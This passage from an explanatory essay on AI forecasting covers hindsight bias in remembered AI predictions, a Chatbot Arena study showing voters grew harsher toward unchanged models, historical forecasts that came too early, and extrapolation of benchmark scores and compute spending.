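The bias appeared whether or not people had made a prediction. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast what they would have said beforehand. About two thirds gave events that they thought had happened higher probabilities than the median of the students who had actually predicted, much the same result as in the main experiment. Psychologists now call this a hypothetical design and the main experiment a memory design. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* explains both terms and uses a memory design to study players' predictions of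 their own matches. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both designs in one experiment. They also found that when people judged an outcome first with hindsight and then as if they did not know it, their second estimates were lower, so people can at least partly set an outcome aside when asked.

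### A justified change of mind and a false memory

Giving an event a higher probability after it happens is often correct. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls, where every proportion is equally likely at the start. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the fifth will be blue is 50%. If the fifth is blue, the chance of blue on the next draw rises to (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 57%. The person can then rightly say that blue was likelier than it had seemed, but their estimate before the fifth draw was still 50%.

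Someone can likewise conclude correctly that by 2022 the scaling laws made a system like ChatGPT probable, but falsely remember having thought so at the time.

Fischhoff and Beyth attribute the mistake to anchoring, in which people trying to recall an old opinion start from their present one and usually don't adjust it far enough. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, see the bias as a by-product of useful learning. In their experiments, people's memories of earlier estimates shifted even when they had learned facts only about other things in the same domain. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports a replication in which people's estimates for new items also improved.

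This finding matters for AI timelines because it means that people's memory of a forecast can change before the forecast resolves. Human-level AI has not arrived, but someone who predicted in 2019 that it would arrive in 2060, and who has since watched AI prove theorems, may now remember having said 2050.

People can also misremember what they expected without feeling that the event was obvious. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, yet their recalled expectations still moved towards what had happened. So someone who was astonished by ChatGPT may still underestimate how wrong they had been.

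### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. A difference of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

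*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a more recent paper, reports a similar figure. When 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, their memories had shifted 0.36 standard deviations towards their actual performance.

The effect on AI forecasts could be smaller than this, because Guilbault and colleagues found less bias for real events than for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. It could also be larger, because Fischhoff and Beyth found more bias after months than after two weeks, and many AI forecasts are now several years old.

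Guilbault and colleagues found no less hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, and suggests that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might work better.

### Testing it on AI forecasts

No study seems to have compared people's forecasts about AI with what they later remember forecasting. Such a study would not be hard to run, and *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* offers a model. Canadians and Americans predicted several outcomes of the pandemic, such as case rates in various countries. Two months later, they learned the results and tried to recall their predictions. For comparison, the researchers also recruited participants who had made no earlier predictions.

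A study of remembered AI forecasts would start with people whose dated forecasts are recorded under their names, such as the members of LEAP, the participants in the XPT, and the researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that those researchers did not significantly change their forecasts for human-level AI between the two surveys, so each has a fairly stable early opinion to remember. The study would have to ask people without warning what they had predicted and prevent them from checking their old answers, which rules out Metaculus users who can look up their own histories.

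The questions should include milestones that AI has reached, such as gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and others that it has not, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans. If people originally gave both kinds the same probability but recall a higher one for the milestones AI has reached, forgetting alone cannot explain the difference. As in the Nixon study, researchers should also ask what each person believes AI can do, since many people disagree about it. Such a study would need about 55 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.39 standard deviations. Detecting half that shift would take a little over 200 people, still fewer than LEAP's 300 or more experts.

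Even careful forecasters have gaps that false memories could fill, such as Lifland's forgotten reasons for the 2024 revisions.

### Why the forecast has to be on paper

A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.81. If the forecaster remembers the 10% as 58%, as the line fitted to the Nixon data implies, the score appears to be 0.18, better than answering 50% every time. The miss looks like modest success, so the forecaster sees no reason to change methods. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a subtler problem. Someone who gave 30% and remembers 50% may resolve to prepare better for events at 50%, and will be unprepared again when the next event they rate at 30% happens.

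The essay *Hindsight bias* recommends writing predictions down, and quotes Fischhoff's later remark that people who underestimate past surprises subject their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests". In August 2023, Planned Obsolescence applied this advice to AI, urging experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025 immediately because language models had surprised most of them.

Writing down a forecast helps only if someone looks at it again. Fischhoff and Beyth's students wrote theirs down but misremembered them because they could not see the sheets. A probability alone also does not prevent the AI effect. Someone who recorded a 5% chance of fluent machine conversation by 2025 can accept the miss and still call conversation trivial. If they had also written that conversation requires understanding, they would have to either credit the machine with understanding or admit that their theory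 was mistaken. Forecasters therefore have reason to record their arguments along with their probabilities, as the XPT's participants did and as Steinhardt did before the second round of benchmark forecasts.

Members of the public seldom have a record of what they expected. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey shows what 2,000 Americans expected as a group, but an individual who now says they predicted conversational AI, or that nobody could have, is usually relying on memory alone.

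## Blind votes on unchanged chatbots: evidence that standards rise

Users have complained that almost every popular chatbot "got dumber" after its release, and sometimes they were right. In 2024 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in how they handled several tasks. But people also become dissatisfied with an unchanged product when they start to expect more of it. Telling these cases apart takes repeated judgments of one unchanged system by people who don't know which system they are judging.

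*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes records from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers from anonymous AI models. Over 15 months, voters became steadily harsher about models that had not changed.

### Adaptation level and the hedonic treadmill

The psychologist Harry Helson argued in 1964 that people judge a thing against an "adaptation level", a reference formed by the similar things they have experienced. A two-kilogram parcel feels heavier to someone who sorts letters than to someone who moves furniture.

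Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's reference is the average quality of the chatbot answers they have read. After ten answers of quality 50, the reference is 50, so an answer of quality 55 seems good. After ten more answers of quality 70, the reference is 60, and the same answer seems poor.

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to happiness. When people's circumstances improve, their reference point rises too, so their satisfaction drifts back towards where it started, an effect they called a hedonic treadmill. For chatbots, the theory predicts that people will judge an unchanged model more harshly as other models improve, while staying about as satisfied with the current selection of models.

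Researchers who study online reviews have another explanation for falling ratings. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, so its average rating can fall without anyone changing their mind. Adaptation-level theory predicts that the same person will rate more harshly over time, and that newcomers who have already used better AI will rate harshly from the start. Unlike the AI effect, neither explanation requires people to change their view of what counts as intelligence.

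### The threshold for an acceptable answer

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, and two models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or chooses "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform collected more than 240,000 votes within months.

Chen and colleagues model a vote with three quantities: the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, q_a and q_b, and a threshold r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

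max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise chooses the better one, or calls a tie if neither seems better.

A higher threshold can leave the ranking of two models unchanged. Suppose people cast 300 votes comparing the same two models, with no ties, and the stronger model gives the better answer 200 times.

| Quality of the better answer | Stronger model's answer is better | Weaker model's answer is better |
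|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 to 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Above 50 | 150 | 75 |

With a threshold of 40, voters reject both answers 45 times, or 15% of the time. The stronger model wins 170 of the other 255 votes, or two thirds. If voters raise the threshold to 50, they reject both answers 75 times, or 25% of the time, and the stronger model still wins two thirds of the other votes, 150 of 225.

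This works because the stronger chatbot would also have won two thirds of the votes that dropped out. If it had won all 30 of them, its share of the remaining votes would have fallen to 62%. The model alone therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking, so stability has to be checked in the data.

Votes also cannot show whether r rose or q fell. A voter who notices more mistakes because they read more carefully and a voter who has started to demand more will both reject the same answer. Chen and colleagues call both voters pickier.

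### Harsher votes on the same models

Chen and colleagues started with 1,795,852 blind votes cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed. A fixed model was either a dated version that a company promises not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, or a model whose parameters anyone can download. They excluded 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models in different months.

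They then estimated how the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed over time for each pair of models. Each pair had its own starting level, so a shift towards weaker or stronger models on the site could not produce a trend. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18.

Fourteen chatbot pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The pairs include some of the strongest chatbots available in 2023, such as GPT-4's June 2023 version against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, as well as small open models.

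The estimate of 1.71 points a month probably overstates the pace over the whole period. At that rate the share would have risen by about 26 points between May 2023 and August 2024, but when Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the rise was 17.8 points, or about 1.2 points a month. Of all the votes, 92% were cast in 2024, when the rise was steeper, and the typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site for only about two months. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

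The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed about the same. When voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time, and this share did not change in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). If the quality of the two models' answers followed independent bell curves of equal width, a higher threshold would have raised the stronger model's share by about one point over those months, too little for these data to detect.

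The ranking was less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. From December, it stayed four to six points below its May level. The claim that people's standards changed while their rankings held steady therefore depends mainly on votes from 2024.

Across all votes on the site, including those on new models, the share rejecting both answers hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Meanwhile, the average model's rating rose by 245 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Harsher voting on the same pairs added 17.8 percentage points to the rejection rate, and better models took away nearly as much, as the treadmill predicts.

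### Returning voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues tested whether individual voters had changed by using an identifier that Arena derives from each voter's network address. Among the 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared votes by the same identifier on the same pair of chatbots, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, but this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

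Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues compared each identifier's first recorded vote by time of arrival. For the same pair of models, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. First votes in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those in May 2023.

Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next. Arena chooses which models a voter sees, so the test is close to an experiment. When the previous model was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a "both are bad" vote was 0.11 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.09. This fits Helson's idea that people judge against a reference built up over long experience, which one more answer should barely move.

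People's standards also seem to have formed mostly outside Arena. Across months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 7.3 percentage points for each 100-point rise in the average model's rating. If better models caused that rise, and each voter judged models against the average of those seen in their last N votes, a previous model rated 100 points higher would increase the share by 7.3/N percentage points. The data make an effect above about 0.07 percentage points unlikely, so N would have to be at least 100. But the average identifier cast fewer than four votes. Voters who were adapting to better AI must therefore have encountered most of it elsewhere, which fits newcomers' harsh votes.

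### Other explanations

Harder requests, changes to the site, changes in how companies ran the models, or a different crowd of voters could also have raised the share of "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues tested each of these explanations.

| Possible cause | How they tested it | Remaining rise, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Main estimate | 1.71 |
| Harder requests | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
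| Harder requests | Used only easy, single-question requests in English | 1.30 |
| Changed operation of models | Used only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changed operation of models | Used only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changed site | Compared votes only within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Changed site | Compared votes only within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
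| Changed crowd | Compared each identifier with itself | 1.90 |

The most serious gap in this evidence is that requests may have become harder. People who learn what chatbots can do may ask for more, and the same model will then fail more often even if no one's standards have risen. The public log contains no text, so the study relies on labels that a language model gave each request, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge. Two requests with identical labels can differ greatly in difficulty.

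Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features of the requests would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the trend. That figure assumes that complete information about the requests would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the unmeasured features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much, which is much less reassuring. The rise on easy requests is better evidence, because their difficulty had the least room to grow and they still show three quarters of the trend.

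**Changes in how companies ran the models.** A company can alter a model's instructions or its limit on answer length without changing its parameters. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues tracked the length of each model's answers. Length was stable for only eight of the 40 models they checked. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by about 6% a month, even after adjusting for the length and language of the requests. Its parameters were fixed, so either the requests or the settings must have changed. The eight stable models still show a rise of 1.16 points a month, so such changes cannot explain most of the trend.

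Answer length would not reveal a change in how the site displayed answers, and display can strongly affect votes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government site, similar to Arena, that sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. But among answers that appeared gradually, speed made no detectable difference to votes. Only a wholesale switch in display would be likely to affect votes much, and that would cause a jump rather than a climb over many months.

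The site's public source code changed 56 times during the period, and 11 of the changes were large. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the large changes and by the same average at 36 comparison dates. Two of the shifts at large changes were statistically significant, and both were falls. The dates are when programmers changed the code, and visitors may have seen the new version at a different time.

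The apparent rise in standards could reflect a change in who was voting, because each identifier stands for a network address, not a person. Students at a university may share an address, and an internet provider may give a customer's old one to somebody else, so a harsher voter could replace a milder one under the same identifier. Large shared networks should be among the busiest identifiers, but the rise was still 1.83 points a month without the most active 1%. The result for newcomers is weaker evidence, because people who arrived in 2024 may have differed from early enthusiasts in ways unrelated to their experience of AI.

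A change in who was voting seems to have affected the results at least briefly. On 7 August 2024, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Gradual adaptation cannot produce such a jump, but an influx of different voters could. The trend doesn't depend on that final week, since the rise is 1.56 points a month without it, but the August 2024 figure of 17.8 points is probably somewhat inflated.

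Chen and colleagues also found that rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. This is good evidence that the companies did not each let their own models deteriorate. It doesn't rule out harder requests or a new crowd of voters, which would also have affected every model at once.

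Another criticism of Arena has less force here. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing and unequal sampling of models distort its rankings. That affects which model comes first, but Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models with itself.

### The limits of the votes

The rise in rejections is well established, and higher standards are probably the main reason. It is harder to show that better AI raised those standards. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as press coverage or voters' skill at spotting errors, would fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by having people use either stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

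Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they probably follow new models more closely than most people and may adapt faster. Pew surveys a representative sample, but it asks people about concern and excitement rather than having them judge a fixed system.

The votes also don't record what voters had forecast or how surprised they were by AI's progress. A voter who rejected GPT-4's answers in 2024 may have predicted in 2022 that AI would improve this quickly, or may have been astonished that it did. The date by which that voter expected human-level AI could have moved earlier or later as their standards for chatbot answers rose.

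### After August 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on later votes, although some data are available. LMArena (2025), which now runs the site, released about 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. According to *Arena 140K*, a page from Stanford's AIMS Lab, which is unconnected with the AIMS survey of public attitudes, the data still include votes that rejected both answers. But the site introduced a new interface on 27 May, which leaves less than two months of votes on the new version. At the earlier rate, the share of "both are bad" votes would rise by only about three percentage points in that time, and 140,000 votes spread over 53 models leave few for each pair.

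Other evidence from after August 2024 concerns products that kept changing, so it can't distinguish rising standards from changes in quality. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. Among posts asking for help, the share reporting that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while the share asking how to use it fell from 61% to 26%. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that users had developed firmer expectations.

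The change is smaller than it looks, because requests for help became less common. As a share of all posts, complaints that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Posts claiming a recent drop in quality rose from 3.9% in November 2023 to 5.0% two years later, but the fitted trend was flat. The use of "dumb" and similar words was also flat, at about 1%. People may have raised their standards without posting about it, or ChatGPT may have improved fast enough to meet their rising standards.

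Private conversations suggest that users became more satisfied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a user's next message showed satisfaction with the previous answer. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The measure is poor, since the model's labels agreed with human judges only slightly more often than chance. Disappointed users who left would also be missing from the later figures.

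*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 paper, reports a month-long experiment in which people talked with AI designed either to seek a relationship with them or to avoid one. Participants found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging and likeable on average, but its appeal faded over the month, while their ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable. They got used to the AI's charm without raising their standard for useful answers. A month may have been too short to detect such a rise, because the share of "both are bad" votes on Arena rose by less than two points in that time.

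## Why forecasts erred in both directions

Since 2020 most forecasters have underestimated AI, but the failed forecasts from earlier decades that people still quote overestimated it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. An explanation of the recent underestimates should also account for Simon's error and for several newer forecasts that predicted advances too soon.

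### Forecasts that came too early

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not yet |
| Researchers surveyed in 2016 | A robot folds laundry as well as people do | 2021 | Robots fold clothes slowly |
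| Researchers surveyed in 2016 | AI beats the best *Angry Birds* players | 2023 (90% sure) | Not by June 2023 |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Neural networks read scans better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Partly true; radiologists still in demand |

The 1996 theorem was the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. It counts only under a generous definition of "important".

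Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, advised people to stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept hiring them. According to *The New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. That is a fair description of his technical forecast, but his career advice was worse because it drew a conclusion about an occupation from a forecast about one task. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

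Driverless cars arrived late and in a few places at a time. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By late 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities. A forecast of driverless taxis by 2021 was right only if it meant service in some places, because service everywhere was still far off.

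Since 2024 several companies have shown robots folding clothes, though more slowly than a shop assistant, and robots still fail at most real household tasks. *Angry Birds* is different because large laboratories had little reason to spend money on it. Since 2012 researchers have run a contest for programs that play the game, but the entrants have mostly been small university teams. The missed forecast may therefore be weak evidence of what AI could have done with more effort.

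### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few famous mistakes can't show whether such errors were typical of early forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range. Dates fifty years apart were common.

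Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered at about the same distance. This looks like a shorter version of Platt's "30 years away".

The data do not support the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

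Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, and other writers repeated the claim. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had mistaken a column recording how each prediction was justified for one recording who was an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each forecaster's field.

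| Author's field | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Research on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Anything else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed, although each was small. People who work on general AI may know something that others don't, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon.

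Published predictions also tend to give early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the collection, after removing duplicates and survey results, with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. AI Impacts suggests this is because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

The view that the whole field was wildly optimistic rests largely on the few people, such as Simon, who published dates. The cleaned collection has six predictions from before 1980, and all six expected a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But in the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many researchers, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

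The 15 failed forecasts in the collection also all had to err by predicting human-level AI too early, because a forecast is shown to be wrong when its date passes without human-level AI, but nobody can show that a forecast was too late until human-level AI arrives.

### Does the direction depend on the subject?

In recent years, forecasters seem to have expected too little progress in language and mathematics, and too much in the physical world and the economy. The milestones in the researcher surveys and most of the benchmark forecasts fit the pattern for language and mathematics. Forecasts about laundry and driverless cars fit the pattern for the physical world, as do the XPT's forecasts of cheap hydrogen and carbon removal.

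Economic forecasts fit this pattern less well, because forecasters were broadly right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by 2026. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. Forecasters deserve only modest credit, because a forecast that national output or employment will not change sharply within two years is right nearly every time.

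One effect of AI on GDP is already visible, but it comes from building AI rather than using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that investment in AI data centres, including their chips and networks, was about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. The net contribution to GDP is smaller because statisticians subtract imports, and many of the chips come from abroad.

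Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that economists have mostly doubted that AI is behind recent job losses, and that many blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment. The survey asked economists, technology workers and professional forecasters about 2030. If AI advances at the fastest pace they considered, they expect GDP growth at rates not seen since the Second World War and a smaller share of people in work. They therefore think the change has hardly begun, not that the economy will stay as it is.

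Revenue is an economic measure, but it doesn't fit the pattern, because even AI Digest's enthusiastic readers expected only about half of what the leading companies earned. There are exceptions in software and mathematics too. The same readers overestimated progress on SWE-bench, and Simon, Newell and Turing all expected abilities that language models now have to arrive decades sooner than they did. The Epoch AI researcher who scored the AI Digest survey had expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and thought 75% a reasonable forecast, but the score was 40.7%. A year later, forecasters' typical mistake on the same benchmark was to guess far too low.

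The steps between a capable program and the forecast event may predict the direction of the error better than the subject does. A company can train a new model, test it on a benchmark and sell it to millions of subscribers within months. A hospital needs approvals and someone to take responsibility before it can use a model, and physical work requires a robot with hands. This difference also explains why revenue grew so quickly while employment hardly changed. It doesn't explain Simon's errors, which most likely occurred because the computers of 1965 were millions of times too weak.

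Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from spending time and money, and project managers can forecast it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Many forecasters had classed mathematical discovery as insight, but it looks as though enough computing and training turned a good part of it into grind, since AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

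### Exponential growth

People extrapolate rapid growth badly, even when they can see the numbers. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value. The underestimates were worse for faster growth. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

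In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later it reaches about 22,000. Someone who instead adds the last increase, 93, five more times gets 613, less than 3% of the right answer.

Few AI forecasters make such a crude mistake. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected revenue to double or triple. This is closer to Wagenaar and Sagaria's model of the bias, in which people sense that a series multiplies but underestimate the factor.

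Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and Epoch AI checked how often they did.

| Quantity | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

The ranges for revenue were by far the worst. This fits growth bias, since revenue is the only quantity here that can keep multiplying without nearing a ceiling. But the outdated starting figure in the survey also pushed the revenue forecasts down, and a single question is not enough to separate the two causes.

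### Steady progress that looks sudden

Benchmark scores cannot grow exponentially for long, because the maximum is 100%. Log-odds is a more useful scale, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

Todd admits missing that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first is a step of 0.71 and the second a step of 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% also adds two percentage points, but it is a step of only 0.20.

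On this scale, we can expect a model's log-odds to rise in a straight line if its ability grows by the same amount each year and the difficulties of a benchmark's problems follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. The score itself rises slowly at first, while the model can solve only the easy problems. It rises faster once the model's ability reaches the middle of the range, where each year's gain brings many more problems within reach.

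Here is a score that starts at 1% and gains exactly 1 in log-odds every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 80% | 92% |

In year 2 the benchmark looks nearly impossible, and a forecaster who extends the latest gain of four points a year would expect a score of 19% in year 5. The actual score that year is 60%, even though underlying progress has not sped up. Newspapers would still report a breakthrough around year 4.

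Real benchmarks depart from this curve, so the log-odds scale removes one common source of surprise but not all of them. Some benchmarks contain faulty questions that keep even a perfect solver below 100%, and scores can jump when a company tries a new training method, as MATH scores did with Minerva.

### FrontierMath and the choice of starting point

At the end of 2025 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%, or −0.38 in log-odds. If forecasters assumed that 2026 would bring the same gain as 2025, their forecast would depend heavily on which score they used for the end of 2024, because OpenAI announced its o3 result that December.

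| Score used for the end of 2024 | Log-odds gain in 2025 | Implied score, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the best before o3 | 3.52 | 96% |
| 18.7%, o3 as Epoch AI measured it | 1.09 | 67% |
| 24%, o3 as OpenAI announced it | 0.78 | 60% |

The 2% and 24% scores came only weeks apart, but the forecasts extrapolated from them differ by 36 points. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, slightly above the roughly 91% given by even the steepest extrapolation.

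The rise from the 2% starting point partly reflects a change to the test during the year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a new version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* work out at about 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version. Part of the climb from there to 94% came from the correction.

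The exact effect of the faulty problems can't be known without running the same models on both versions of the test, but we can calculate an extreme case. Suppose no model could get credit on a faulty problem. Then scores of 24% and 40.7% on all the problems equal 41% and 70% on the sound ones, and repeating that gain gives 89% for the end of 2026 instead of 60%. Models probably solved some of the faulty problems, so the correct figure is probably between the two. Much of the apparent advantage of the 2% starting point may come from the faults in the old test.

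Very low scores also make trend estimates unreliable. On a test of 290 problems, 2% is about six right answers. Three right answers would be 1% and nine would be 3%, and those two scores differ by 1.1 in log-odds, more than the gain from 24% to 40.7%. A couple of lucky guesses can therefore change the estimated rate of progress by more than a year of research does.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by fitting a line through many models over several years, so no single score matters much. When the history is too short for that, as it was for FrontierMath, it is better to extrapolate from both before and after a jump and give a range that covers both results. AI Digest's respondents did neither, and Epoch AI found that their median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. People who saw the jump seem to have treated some of it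 as the new normal pace.

### Money, and two trends at once

Scores rise partly because companies spend more on computing, so anyone who forecasts scores is also making an assumption about budgets, even if unknowingly. The 2026 AI100 panel estimated that the cost of developing a leading model rose from about $5 million to about $500 million in five years, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. In 2021, someone who expected budgets to double every two years would have predicted a cost of about $28 million and a much weaker model.

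The growth has continued. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. At that rate, the record would have grown about ninefold by the time of publication.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts trends in computing and investment among the few inputs with predictive value, because the economics of hardware constrain them and investors are risking their own money. Cotra's 2020 model came close on spending and on the price of computation, which is some evidence for this. Underestimated budgets explain some of the forecasts that progress would be slower than it was. They probably explain more of the error among surveyed researchers, who answered in a few minutes, than among people who built models.

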